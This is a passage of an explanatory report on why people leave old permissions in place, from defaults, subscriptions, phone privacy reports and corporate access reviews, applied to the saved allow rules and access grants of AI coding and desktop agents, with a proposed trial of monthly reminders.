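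Several of these reasons can apply to the same person. The developer with 72 rules may have forgotten most of them, and even if she remembered them, she might decide that reading them wasn't worth the time.

### Why presets last

Defaults have a large effect on average, but the size of the effect varies a great deal. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared requiring people to opt out of an option with requiring them to opt in to it. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

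Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three reasons why people might keep a preset. Keeping it takes no effort. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever set it. And they may see it as the way things already are, so that changing it feels like giving something up.

All three could apply to a saved allow rule. The developer's rule for `npm test` stays in force if she does nothing, and she would lose a convenience by deleting it. Endorsement seems less likely because she created the rule herself, but Claude Code proposes the wording, and she may take that as advice about how broad the rule should be.

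Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect in any particular setting.

The average could also be too high, since studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with trim-and-fill, a method that uses lopsidedness in the published results to estimate which studies are missing. It added eight studies and raised the average to 0.80, which would mean that the missing studies had found large effects. They advise caution, partly because one of their tests for bias is unreliable when results differ this much.

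In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) applied a harsher correction to a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, it was 0.23. They considered the evidence for this group undecided.

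Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that both the original and corrected averages are meaningless because they combine results that can't sensibly be compared. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also objects to treating the corrected average as the main finding.

A software company would have to measure directly how strongly its own users stick to a preset, because it can't infer that from either average. Anthropic recently had a good opportunity to measure this.

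### Claude Code's new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. The change affected users differently depending on their plan and any mode they had already chosen.

| Claude Code user | Effect of the change |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra or Team plan, no default mode chosen | Received a notice, and new sessions started in auto mode |
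| Same plans, a different default chosen | Might see a one-time prompt asking whether to switch |
| Default pinned, for example by a Team administrator | No change |
| Enterprise plan, Anthropic's API or another company's cloud platform | Auto mode stayed optional, though Anthropic planned to make it the default within about a month |

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. The change covered Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations. The notice doesn't explain what would happen to people who had already chosen another setting.

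The August change loosened some limits and tightened others for users who had never chosen a mode. Actions that used to wait for their approval could now run if the classifier passed them, and their broadest allow rules no longer had any effect in the new mode. Users could have made either change themselves months earlier, but the company made both without requiring them to look at a single rule.

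If most people stay in auto mode, the effort of switching out of it can't be much of the reason, because leaving auto mode for a session takes only a moment. They might stay because they trust Anthropic's recommendation, which came with several pages of safety results. They might also like the new mode, or not have noticed the change.

To measure the default effect, Anthropic would need to know what similar users would have done under the old default. Neither the August announcement nor its October update gives the number of people who kept the new setting. Even a high number wouldn't be enough, because some people would have chosen auto mode whatever the default was.

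The best way to measure the default's effect would be to delay the change for a randomly chosen group of users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of people working mainly in auto mode rose from 20% in July to 85% in September among users who got the change, but only to 30% in the delayed group. The default's effect would be 85 − 30 = 55 percentage points, and the other 10 points of the increase would come from whatever else had changed.

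A week before the switch, Anthropic stopped charging users on these plans for the extra text the classifier processes, which gave them another reason to choose auto mode. It also publicised the test results. A simple comparison of July with September would mix the effects of these two changes with the effect of the default.

Anthropic would also have to report the groups in the table separately, because including people who had pinned a default would make the effect look smaller. People who saw the one-time prompt had to reconsider an old setting. If many of them switched, that would suggest they had been keeping their earlier choice out of habit. It wouldn't prove it, because the company asking the question was also recommending one of the answers.

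It would help to measure how many users know which mode they are in, because someone who stays in auto mode for six months without realizing it hasn't really accepted the setting.

### What happens when a payment card is replaced

A subscription is more like an allow rule than a company's preset is, because people sign up for it themselves and it continues until they cancel it. Subscriptions also provide a natural experiment when a bank replaces a payment card. The subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep the service, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it.

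Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used this to study ten popular services in the United States, including entertainment, security and newspaper subscriptions. Their data came from a large payment card network and covered August 2017 to December 2021. They selected accounts whose card was replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after the person signed up, and followed each account for about two years. The sample had about 870,000 account-service pairs, or 635,000 without the people who dropped a service after one month.

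In an ordinary month, about 2 of every 100 original subscribers left. In the two months around a card replacement, about 16 of every 100 left, or about 8 a month. The researchers used a two-month period because they couldn't date replacements exactly.

Many of those 12 extra people had probably stopped wanting the service before those two months but kept paying for it. The drop looked much the same whether the new card came after 6, 12 or 18 months.

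Some subscribers may have left by accident because they put off entering a new card number for a service they enjoyed. About 20% of accounts that stopped paying for at least two months eventually started paying again. Others may have moved the subscription to another card, which would look like a cancellation because the researchers couldn't link one person's accounts. Einav and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the pattern, since spending on groceries and petrol recovered fully after the card was replaced. If people had generally switched to another card, that spending should have stayed lower.

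The researchers then estimated how much longer inertia kept people subscribed. They did this in two ways because the data fit two different explanations.

In the first explanation, people don't think about the subscription in most months. Einav and colleagues estimated that, for the average service, a subscriber has an 18% chance of making an active decision in a given month. At that rate, someone who no longer wants a service would take five or six months on average to decide. The monthly estimates ranged from under 5% for one service to 50% for another. Inattention raised the services' revenue by an average of 87% over what fully attentive subscribers would have paid. For the most affected service, it extended the average subscription from 3.9 months to 14.2.

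In the other model, people know about the subscription every month but find cancelling too much trouble. Under this model, that trouble raised revenue by 120% on average. The model fit the data about as well as the first one for half of the services and slightly worse for the rest.

Einav and colleagues therefore can't tell how often people keep subscriptions because they forget them and how often because cancelling takes effort, although they think inattention is probably the larger factor. They cite a survey by the firm West Monroe, in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. The average respondent spent more than three times their first estimate. This supports forgetting as the explanation, because people who had only put off cancelling would still know what they were paying for.

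People could forget permissions even more often than subscriptions, since an unwanted subscription appears on a bank statement every month and nothing similar reminds them of an allow rule. The Google users described earlier fit this pattern, as many had forgotten connecting apps that they wanted to remove once they saw the list.

But the 87% can't be applied to permissions. An unwanted subscription costs money every month, so nearly everyone who notices one has a reason to cancel it. An unneeded permission may never harm the person who granted it, so she could notice it and sensibly leave it in place.

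### When is a review worth the time?

A review is worth doing when

chance of finding a bad grant × harm avoided by fixing it > cost of looking

A bad grant here is one that the user would narrow or revoke if she saw it. The harm avoided by fixing it is an average, so if a grant has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $5,000 of damage before it would otherwise end, fixing it avoids $50 of harm.

Suppose the developer values her time at $60 an hour and needs ten minutes to read the rules for one project. The numbers in this table are invented.

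| | Example A: hobby project | Example B: work project |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Backed-up files in a sandbox | A customer database |
| Cost of looking | $10 | $10 |
| Chance of finding a bad grant | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that a bad grant causes damage in the next year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |
| Size of the damage | $400 | $50,000 |
| Harm avoided by fixing a bad grant | $40 | $250 |
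| Expected benefit of the review | 5% × $40 = $2 | 40% × $250 = $100 |

In Example A, she would spend $10 of her time to avoid $2 of expected harm, so skipping the review is reasonable. In Example B, the review is worth ten times what it costs, even though any one bad grant is much less likely to cause damage. The review would still break even if the chance of damage were 1 in 2,000.

Making the review quicker can change whether it is worth doing. If a clearer list let her check the hobby project in two minutes, the cost would fall to $2, the same as the benefit. She could also read only the broadest rules, which pose most of the danger.

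If she deletes a rule she still uses, she will have to answer more prompts. That inconvenience should be subtracted from the benefit, but the formula leaves it out. It also leaves out the chance that she tries to make the change and fails. If the controls were so confusing that she succeeded only one time in ten, the $100 benefit in Example B would shrink to $10, and the review would no longer be clearly worthwhile.

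There is little direct evidence on how strongly effort discourages people from reviewing permissions. Experiments on other choices suggest that small hassles can matter. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which covers changes that make an option easier or harder to choose, gives an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations for adding inconvenience, similar to its 0.58 for defaults. But the inconvenience estimate comes from only five results, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.19.

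### Why users may get the sums wrong

The developer can't know how likely she is to find a bad grant until she looks. She has to guess from memory, which the Android quizzes showed to be unreliable. Someone who remembers three narrow rules but has forgotten a broad one will underestimate how useful a review would be.

Experience can mislead her too. In Example B, a bad grant has a 1 in 200 chance of causing damage in a year. After that year, 199 of every 200 people in her position will have seen nothing go wrong, just as they would with a completely safe grant, and many will conclude that their rules are fine.

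Other people may also bear some of the harm. If the agent leaks the customer database, the customers and her employer will bear most of the $50,000. Suppose her own share is $1,000, mostly in lost time and an unpleasant month at work. Fixing the bad grant would save her $5 on average, and the review would be worth 40% × $5 = $2 to her. So skipping the review could make sense for her even if it is a bad decision for everyone else.

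A user could overestimate or underestimate the work a review takes. A review may sound tedious, yet many of the Google users had only a few apps to check. A Claude Code user might expect one list and find that she has rules in twenty projects.

It is also easy to put off a task that takes effort today and may never have a visible benefit. Einav and colleagues describe earlier work by the economists DellaVigna and Malmendier on how firms can profit from people who are overconfident about what they will do later. Automatic renewal, for example, can be profitable when customers are sure they will cancel next month but then don't.

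Some people seem to foresee that they might forget to cancel a subscription. Einav and colleagues also describe a field experiment with a European newspaper, in which Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain varied whether a subscription would renew or end automatically. Fewer people signed up when it would renew.

Similar overconfidence could affect how people grant permissions. A developer in a hurry might allow every Python command and plan to replace the rule with a narrower one on Friday. If she had known she wouldn't come back to it, she might have taken the extra minute to write the narrower rule then.

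### Permissions that users can't withdraw

A user may also leave an old permission in place because she has no clear way to revoke it. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems, nearly all from research papers, that let each user have her own limits on what an agent may do. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it.

Two of those six allow changes only between sessions. A user who realises several hours into a task that she has given the agent too much access can't narrow that access without ending the session. Another two systems, outside the six, update their rules according to what the user approves and refuses while the agent works. She can't prevent or undo those updates, so an approval she gives when tired could become a lasting rule.

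The count probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary users. Most of these systems are prototypes, and researchers who want to show that a new kind of limit works may have little reason to build a settings page. Some systems may also have controls that their papers don't mention. In five of the systems, software predicts suitable permissions from the user's request or other context. If a predicted permission ends with the task, users have less need to revoke it later.

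Even so, the result shows that researchers have focused more on setting permissions than on changing them. Twelve of the 21 systems try to reduce the work of setting permissions, while six clearly let users change them afterwards.

The five commercial agents did better overall. Michael and Roesner concluded that most of them let users change permissions over time. They tested the agents in late May and early June 2026 using new accounts, and gave each chatbot access to a test Gmail account and each desktop agent access to a folder. They asked for tasks that used this access, then withdrew it, repeated the tasks to see whether the agent failed, and checked whether the menus showed the change.

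Claude Cowork was a clear exception. Once a session had permission to read or delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke it within the app. A new session started without the permission, so a user could easily think it had ended. But the old session stayed in the app's history and still had the permission when reopened. The only permanent remedies the researchers found were to use the computer's own privacy settings, if it had suitable ones, or to uninstall the app.

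A permission like this is easy to forget because it does nothing until someone reopens the old session. A user who wanted to continue last month's work could unknowingly restore the agent's permission to delete files.

Anthropic may have changed this since June, but its October announcement about Claude apps concerns the default mode and doesn't mention withdrawing access to a folder. Auto mode wouldn't solve the problem, because a classifier that checks each action doesn't end the underlying permission.

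ChatGPT's agent mode operates a web browser on a remote computer. Michael and Roesner found no permissions they could set for that browser, so even a careful user would have had none to review. The agent freely did things there that needed permission elsewhere in ChatGPT, such as opening Gmail.

Another study suggests that such gaps are common. In *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026), Zhang and Wang reviewed 18 commercial web agents. According to Michael and Roesner, Zhang and Wang found that options for withdrawing access were sometimes missing or deceptive, that permissions often weren't detailed enough, and that agents could receive broader access than the user had chosen on the screen.

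That last problem can affect even a user who reviews her settings regularly. Suppose she agrees to let an agent read one message, and the product connects it to her whole mailbox. If the settings page shows only the choice she made, she will find it reasonable and leave the broader access in place.

Most commercial products offer some kind of control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agents in use as of April 2026 and found that 14 let people write rules, 15 ask for approval during a task and 16 let people limit what the agent can reach. A product with any of these controls can still make old choices hard to find or change, so the counts don't show how many let users review their permissions properly.

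Revoking a permission may also come too late to stop something the agent has already started. For example, an agent might send a payment, get no reply and be about to try again when the user withdraws its access. The second payment won't go out, but the first may still have gone through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem and suggests that recovery should depend on whether the other service can cancel a request, prevent duplicates and report what happened. Until services can do that reliably, the user would also have to check with the bank whether the first payment went through.

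## Do reminders and activity reports bring people back to their settings?

Reminders can bring people back to their settings for at least about a week, and they seem to work better when they show how an app has used its access. The best evidence is a field study of 23 Android users. Most opened a new permission screen within days of getting it, then lost interest until they started receiving daily reports. Nobody seems to have run a similar test over several months, or with the permissions people give to AI agents.

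### What a message can help with

If the developer's coding agent reminded her to review her 72 saved rules, the wording of the reminder would affect how much of the review she still had to do herself.

| Message | What she might see | What it helps her do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare reminder | "You have 72 saved rules" | Remember that the rules exist |
| Activity report | "Your Python rule ran 140 scripts last month" | Remember the rule, understand its scope and judge whether she needs it |
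| Prompt with a way to revoke | "Keep or remove your Python rule?" | Remember the rule, find it and change it |

After a simple reminder, a user still has to open the list of permissions and make sense of it. A prompt with a "Remove" button saves her the search but gives her no reason to choose either answer, so she might press "Keep" as automatically as she approves an agent's commands.

An activity report gives the user something to judge, but it covers only what the agent has already done. If the agent used Python last month just to reformat dates, the report will look reassuring, even though its standing permission would let it run any script.

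### A week with the controls, then eight days of reports

In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) followed 23 people for 22 days in 2014 to find out whether people need prompting as well as controls. Android then made people accept all of an app's permissions when they installed it. A hidden permission manager, AppOps, let them switch permissions off one at a time, but 21 of the 23 participants had never used it.

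For the first week, the researchers only recorded what the apps did. They then gave people AppOps and announced it once by email and text message. A week later, they began showing people a full-screen report each day, at a random time between 11am and 8pm. Each report covered one type of data (location, contacts, calendar or call logs), gave the number of times apps had accessed it, and named three of those apps. One button opened AppOps, another showed more detail, and a third let people keep sharing the data.

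| | AppOps alone (7 days) | AppOps and daily reports (8 days) |
|---|---|---|
| People who opened AppOps | 22 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Times they opened it | 51 | 69 |
| People who restricted an app | 15 | 16 |
| Permissions restricted | 272 | 122 |
| Permissions restored | 1 | 6 |

Participants had AppOps for a week before the reports began, so the researchers could see how people used the controls without regular prompts. They used them a lot at first, but use soon fell, from 39% of participants on the third day with AppOps to 4% on the seventh.

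After the reports began, people opened AppOps 53 times in response to a report and 15 times on their own (the published counts leave one visit unexplained). Reports also prompted 95 of the 122 new restrictions.

People made 272 restrictions with AppOps alone and 122 after the reports began, but by then they had already switched off much of what they didn't want, so the drop doesn't mean the reports worked less well. The number of people who made restrictions is more informative. Five who had changed nothing during the week with AppOps alone restricted something once the reports began, raising the number who had ever restricted an app from 15 to 20 of the 23. Another 11 who had already made restrictions made more.

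In the last phase, 16 of the 23 participants restricted something, and 14 of them (61% of all participants) did so in direct response to a report. The paper's abstract gives 58% as the share who made further restrictions, which matches neither count.

Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so some of the five latecomers might have used AppOps after another week without reports. The announcement of AppOps was itself a reminder, so the week without reports didn't test the effect of the controls alone. People also had years of all-or-nothing permissions to clear out, so the same reports would probably lead to fewer restrictions on a phone today.

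### Which reports people acted on

The researchers' app delivered 125 reports. People opened AppOps in response to 42% of them, chose to keep sharing in response to 25%, and ignored the other 33%. Only 17 reports (14%) led someone to restrict a permission within ten minutes.

Some reports came at a bad time. One participant always got them at work. Another was out running when a report covered the running app, and dismissed the report in confusion.

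The numbers in the reports seem to have mattered a great deal. People were more likely to open their settings when apps had accessed the data more often, and all eight interviewees said the counts had caught their attention. One of them read that the count was 4,182 and felt he was "being followed by my own phone". A couple of hours after his first report, he blocked a weather app from accessing his location, and later deleted it. The ten-minute limit would have missed this, so the 17 reports are probably an undercount.

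People went on to AppOps in 17 of the 26 cases (65%) where they opened the detailed report, and in 36 of the 99 cases (36%) where they didn't. The detail may have persuaded some of them, but people who ask for more information are probably already thinking of changing something, and the button was labelled "Show me more before I make changes".

A report about one permission also led people to change others. Of the 95 permissions they restricted after a report, 65 were for a different type of data than the report covered. AppOps made this easy by showing all of an app's permissions on one screen. Prange and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their log, where 383 of the 490 scans that found any change found more than one. Getting someone to open the settings may be the hardest part, so it makes sense for a reminder about one permission to lead to a list of several.

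### Did people revoke the right permissions?

Participants seemed satisfied with what they had switched off. They restored only 7 of the 394 permissions they had restricted, about 2%, and in the last phase they did so because an app had stopped working properly. One man, for example, couldn't copy and paste after blocking Facebook from the clipboard.

Fear of breaking something may keep people from removing permissions. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), a study of developers and phone users, some users said they wouldn't remove permissions from a working app in case it crashed. The 2% suggests that removing permissions usually doesn't break anything, or that people don't notice when it does. But two weeks is a short time for problems to show up. Someone who blocks a travel app's access to their location in May might not notice a problem until they use the app in August.

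The reports were also meant to push people toward changing their settings. The researchers highlighted the button for doing so and worded the alternative as "Keep sharing my location", to draw attention to what people would lose by choosing it. Some people may have restricted permissions they would have been content to keep if the choice had looked neutral.

People mostly blocked access because they never opened the app, didn't use the feature, or saw no obvious need for the app to have the data. One person couldn't think why an app called Inkpad needed her location. Such reasons would rarely lead a developer to remove a Python rule that her agent uses every day. A report for agents would need to show each rule's scope next to how many times the agent used it.

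### Does the second reminder work as well as the first?

People responded much less to a second report about the same type of data, which came four days after the first.

| Response | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Opened AppOps | 23 (56%) | 11 (27%) |
| Kept sharing | 5 (12%) | 12 (29%) |
| Ignored it | 13 (32%) | 18 (44%) |

Habituation could explain this, or people may have already dealt with their location settings and had little reason to go back four days later. Almuhimedi and colleagues suggest that repeating a report so soon may be ineffective because people's preferences hadn't changed.

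The second report also showed smaller numbers. The first covered everything since the study began, at least 14 days, and the second covered only about four days. An app that checked someone's location 100 times a day would have shown at least 1,400 accesses in the first report and about 400 in the second. Since people responded more to large counts, the second report might have had less effect even if nobody had become tired of reading the reports.

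The researchers left open whether the reports would keep working over time. They suggested letting people mark the apps they were comfortable with, so that later reports would cover only the others. That would cut repetition, but people could lose track of an app they had approved once, just as they do with a saved rule.

Over several years, people may also decide that changing their settings is pointless. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Neglect to Resignation*, interviewed 31 smartphone users in China up to four times between 2014 and 2023. At first, people mostly saw permissions as something apps needed to work. When they noticed tracking, through targeted adverts or signs that an app was using a sensor, they became more watchful and took steps such as keeping separate accounts. Later, many became resigned because they believed companies could work out a great deal about them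 from other data, whatever they switched off.

The interviews give a reason to doubt that people who respond to a report in the first week will still respond years later. However, they didn't test reminders, and China's large all-purpose apps may make resignation more likely there.

### Apple's notices about background location

Apple has run something like this on a far larger scale. As early as iOS 8, in 2014, iPhones occasionally showed a notice asking whether people wanted an app to keep using their location in the background. In iOS 13, released in September 2019, Apple made the notice an activity report as well by adding a map of where the app had recorded their location. According to a help page from the Wi-Fi company Cloud4Wi, people could change the permission from the notice, which also covered apps that had background access before the upgrade.

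The available figures on its effect come from the advertising industry. MacRumors' *New Figures Suggest Apple's Location Privacy Controls in iOS 13 Are Working* (2020) reports that background location data fell by 68% after iOS 13's release, and data from apps open on the screen fell by 24%, according to Location Sciences, a firm that analyses such data for marketers.

The 68% drop can't all be due to the notice. iDrop News' *Apple’s New Location Privacy Features in iOS 13 Are Working* explains that Apple also removed "Always Allow" from the first request an app makes and added "Allow Once". Newly installed apps would therefore have sent less background data even without reminders. The fall in data from open apps also suggests other causes, because the notice was about background use.

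The percentage also measures the amount of data, which could fall sharply if people restricted just a few apps that collected a lot. iMore's *Background location alerts on iOS 13 are cutting the flow of data* gives a figure for people, citing the same industry source's claim that 80% of those who upgraded in the first six weeks turned off all background tracking. It isn't clear how a firm that receives location data from apps could see a person's settings for all of them.

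Isolating the notice's effect would require following apps that had background access before the upgrade and comparing people who saw the notice with similar people who didn't. The industry figures are still some evidence that many people will restrict an app's access when their phone shows them how the app has used it and lets them act immediately.

The Android Open Source Project's *Background location access reminder* describes a reminder that Google added to Android 10, which appears when an app uses someone's precise location in the background. The page explains how the reminder works but gives no data on its effects.

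### How often should a computer ask?

Apple's experience with Mac permission prompts in 2024 is mostly evidence about how much repetition people will put up with. In test versions of macOS Sequoia, people had to confirm that an app could record their screen every week, and also after restarting or logging out. TidBITS's *Apple reduces excessive Sequoia permission requests, shifts to monthly* (2024) lists Zoom, Slack and Google Chrome among the apps affected.

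Apple switched from weekly to monthly prompts before the public release in response to user complaints, according to MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024). Version 15.1 then made the prompts even less frequent for apps people use regularly, according to iDownloadBlog's *macOS Sequoia 15.1 lessens the frequency of privacy prompts for screen recording*. For someone with five such apps, the first change alone would have cut the number of prompts from 260 to 60 a year.

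These prompts required people to renew an app's access as well as reminding them of it. According to the University of Michigan help page *New Alerts in MacOS Sequoia Regarding Screensharing or Finding a Local Device*, staff couldn't grant access for longer than a month, and an app without it couldn't share their screen. Someone about to join a video meeting would have had little choice but to click "Allow For One Month". Even if nearly everyone clicked it, we would learn little about whether they had thought about the permission.

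Asking less often about regularly used apps means a larger share of prompts concern apps people have stopped using, which they are most likely to want to remove. But a frequently used app with very broad access would also come up less often. None of the coverage gives the number of people who refused a prompt, so it can't show which frequency led to the most useful reviews.

### Reports that people have to look for

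Some companies put the same information on a page and leave people to find it. Android 12 introduced a Privacy Dashboard that shows which apps have used the camera, microphone and other sensors. Twenty participants in the 2022 study by Prange and colleagues had Android 12. Eleven of them didn't know the dashboard existed, and only seven had ever used it. The researchers note that people would normally open it only when they needed it, so low use isn't surprising. Still, an activity report may reach few people unless the system sends it to them.

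Halfway through the same study, the researchers pointed participants to Android's permission screens, which was close to a bare reminder. The log showed no clear rise in permission changes afterwards, but this is weak evidence against reminders. The study app had been quizzing participants about their permissions since the start, so the first week also included reminders of a sort. The log also counted changes that people probably hadn't made themselves, which could have hidden a small effect.

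The quizzes never told people the right answers, though, so someone could get questions wrong for two weeks without learning that an app they thought they had blocked could still use the camera. Almuhimedi and colleagues did give their participants that kind of information.

Google's Security Checkup, another page of this kind, shows saved passwords, recent security activity and the outside apps that can access someone's account, according to Google's *Use Security Checkup to get prepared*. A later version also gave personal recommendations, such as removing unverified apps, as GigaLaw's *Google Updates 'Security Checkup' Feature for Android Users* reported. There seems to be no published test of whether using the checkup leads people to remove more apps. Google users say they want yearly reminders, but they might not act on them.

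### Nobody has tested this with agents

No published study seems to have sent people reminders or reports about an AI agent's standing permissions and recorded what those people did over time. Michael and Roesner reviewed what agent systems let users do, but not how often users do it. Wu and colleagues surveyed 205 people about granting access to data, and Yan's participants supervised a single simulated day.

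*Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that users care about being able to work out afterwards what an agent did, and recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions. An activity report could do this, and the approval logs that Codex can keep already contain much of what a basic report would need.

A sense that something is wrong probably won't lead users to look for such a report. In Yan's experiment, people in all three groups felt highly in control, including those who had set their own rules and then blocked the least overreach.

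It also matters which rules a monthly report lists. The developer adds six rules a month, so if the report listed five, the number she hadn't examined would still grow slowly. But if it listed her five broadest rules first, she could review most of the agent's authority in one sitting.

### A trial that would settle it

A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI could run the trial with existing customers. It would recruit people with, say, ten or more saved rules that were at least three months old, and randomly assign each person to one of four groups for six months.

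| Group | Monthly message |
|---|---|
| No message | None |
| Bare reminder | The number of saved rules, with a link to the list |
| Report | The five broadest rules and what the agent did under each, with the same link |
| Report with buttons | The same report, with buttons to keep, narrow or remove each rule |

Comparing the two middle groups would show the effect of the information, and comparing the last two would show the effect of being able to act immediately. The company would have to describe the study to participants in general terms, because mentioning old permissions would remind everyone, including the group that got no messages.

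Suppose 5% of people who get no messages open their list in a given month, and the company wants to detect a rise to 10%. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 430 people in each group, or roughly 1,700 altogether. That is far more than the 23 people in the phone study but probably a small share of either company's users.

The company would record how often people opened the list, which rules they looked at, and which ones they narrowed, widened or removed. It should report the broadest rules separately, so that deleting ten harmless rules didn't look better than deleting one broad rule for Python. It would also need to record each person's mode, because Claude Code's auto mode already ignores the broadest allow rules, and someone using it might remove one without noticing any difference.

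Regret would be harder to measure. Someone who restores a rule within a month probably shouldn't have removed it, but people can also regret keeping a rule. At the end of the trial, the researchers could show everyone a random sample of their current and removed rules and ask which they would want in force. They could then estimate how many unwanted rules each group had kept and how many useful ones it had removed.

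The same answers would help explain any decline in response to the messages. If people stopped opening the reports in the fourth month but had few unwanted rules left, they had probably finished reviewing their rules. If they still had many, the reports were no longer prompting them to act. The company could then stop the messages for a randomly chosen half of the recipients and follow everyone for another three months to see whether anyone kept reviewing their rules without being asked.

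## Do compulsory review and automatic expiry work better?

Automatic expiry probably works better than compulsory review at removing permissions nobody uses, but it misses dangerous permissions that are used every day. Compulsory review could catch both, because someone has to decide on every grant, but in practice reviewers seem to approve almost everything.

Compulsory review and automatic expiry go further than a reminder, which leaves an old permission in force if the user ignores it. Nobody seems to have tested either on the rules people save for AI agents, so the evidence comes from offices, banks, phones and web browsers.

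### How companies review their employees' access

Employees collect permissions as they change jobs and projects. Someone who moved from accounts to marketing may still be able to approve invoices. In an access review, also called recertification, managers and system owners regularly check lists of these permissions and decide which to keep. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that regulators require such reviews, for example under US laws on company accounts and health records. A large organisation may need hundreds of reviewers to check hundreds of thousands of permissions.

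Groll's doctoral thesis (2025) includes a study of one quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, about 84 each.

| Decision | Permissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Remove | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |

The low removal rate, like Claude Code's 97% approval rate, is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the permissions may have been fine. But Baumer and colleagues interviewed ten access-management specialists, who estimated that, on average, 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organisations are unnecessary. If that were true of this company, about 16,300 of the permissions would have been unnecessary, and the reviewers would have removed at most 5% of them.

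The comparison is rough. The specialists weren't talking about this company, whose earlier reviews may already have removed the most obvious cases. Six of the ten specialists were consultants, and several of the researchers behind both studies worked for Nexis, which sells access-review software. The consultants and the Nexis employees all have some interest in the problem being large.

### Finding approvals that were wrong

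Groll and three colleagues also looked for individual mistakes. They trained a separate model for each reviewer to predict their decisions from facts about the employee and the permission. They had the other reviewers' models vote on each approval, giving more weight to models trained on similar cases. The program flagged an approval as suspicious if less than 60% of the weighted vote favoured keeping the permission.

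In a test on one large computer system, a program flagged 33 of the 34,744 permissions that reviewers had approved. Experts from the companies involved confirmed that 30 of the 33 approvals were wrong. In one case, a system administrator had approved four permissions for two people who had left the company the month before. Their manager knew they had left and had rejected all their other permissions. The experts said other mistakes happened because reviewers decided too hastily or pressed the wrong button.

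The 30 mistakes are some of the best direct evidence that reviewers approve things they shouldn't, but they don't give an error rate. Groll chose a strict setting so the experts would have only a few cases to check. The method also detects a mistake only when other reviewers would probably have decided differently, so it would miss one that nearly everyone makes.

The administrator may have examined the four permissions carefully and still got them wrong, because he or she didn't know the two people had left. There is clearer evidence of a reviewer approving permissions without examining them at an insurance company where one of the specialists worked. The company required reviewers to write a note about each permission, and one reviewer typed only question marks every time.

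### Would a better screen or a stricter preset help?

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people about access reviews for *To Authorize or Not Authorize*. The difficulties they found included the number of permissions, their technical complexity, how often reviews took place, human error and exceptional cases. For example, an employee covering for a colleague on leave may need access that looks wrong to a reviewer.

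They then designed a new screen, AuthzMap, to show reviewers more about employees, their jobs and their access history. They compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. (Jaferian gives the number as 430 in a thesis from the same year, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*.) AuthzMap made people more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. A better screen therefore seems to improve the speed of reviews more reliably than their accuracy.

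Baumer and colleagues tested a simpler change, filling in an answer beforehand. They asked 102 university students to review 160 permissions in an imaginary marketing department. Half were unnecessary, and a one-page description of the department contained enough information to identify them. One group started with "keep" selected for every permission, another started with "remove" selected, and the third had no preset answer.

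| Preset answer | Unnecessary permissions kept (of 80) | Necessary permissions removed (of 80) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 26 minutes |
| Keep | 21 | 7 | 19 minutes |
| Remove | 16 | 13 | 21 minutes |

The researchers don't publish the counts in the middle two columns, but they can be estimated from the average number of removals and the average accuracy score. When "remove" was preset, people removed about four more unnecessary permissions and about five more that someone needed. The number of removals differed reliably between the groups, but accuracy didn't.

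Even without a preset, students kept about a quarter of the unnecessary permissions, although they had the right answers available and nobody would be annoyed with them for removing access. A manager has much less reason to remove anything. Baumer and colleagues point out that people quickly notice when a reviewer wrongly removes access, and that reviewer alone gets the blame. If she wrongly keeps it, the mistake may never be noticed, and she shares the responsibility with everyone who approved it before her.

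Some students barely tried. One accepted all 160 permissions and another rejected all of them, in each case matching the preset answer. Six people finished in six minutes or less, which allows little more than two seconds per decision. Their average accuracy score was 77%, compared with 87% for the permissions before the review. On average, the department would have been better off without their reviews, though this is based on only six people.

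The study is still mildly encouraging about compulsory review, because almost everyone improved the permissions. It is harder to get the same effort from a busy manager every quarter, or from a developer who would much rather write code.

### Renewing access to a bank account

Open banking gives a better idea of what happens when people must act to keep a permission. A customer might let a budgeting app read her accounts at several banks so she can see all her spending in one place. From September 2019, EU rules let banks give the app access without checking the customer's identity each time, provided she proved it at the start and again at least every 90 days.

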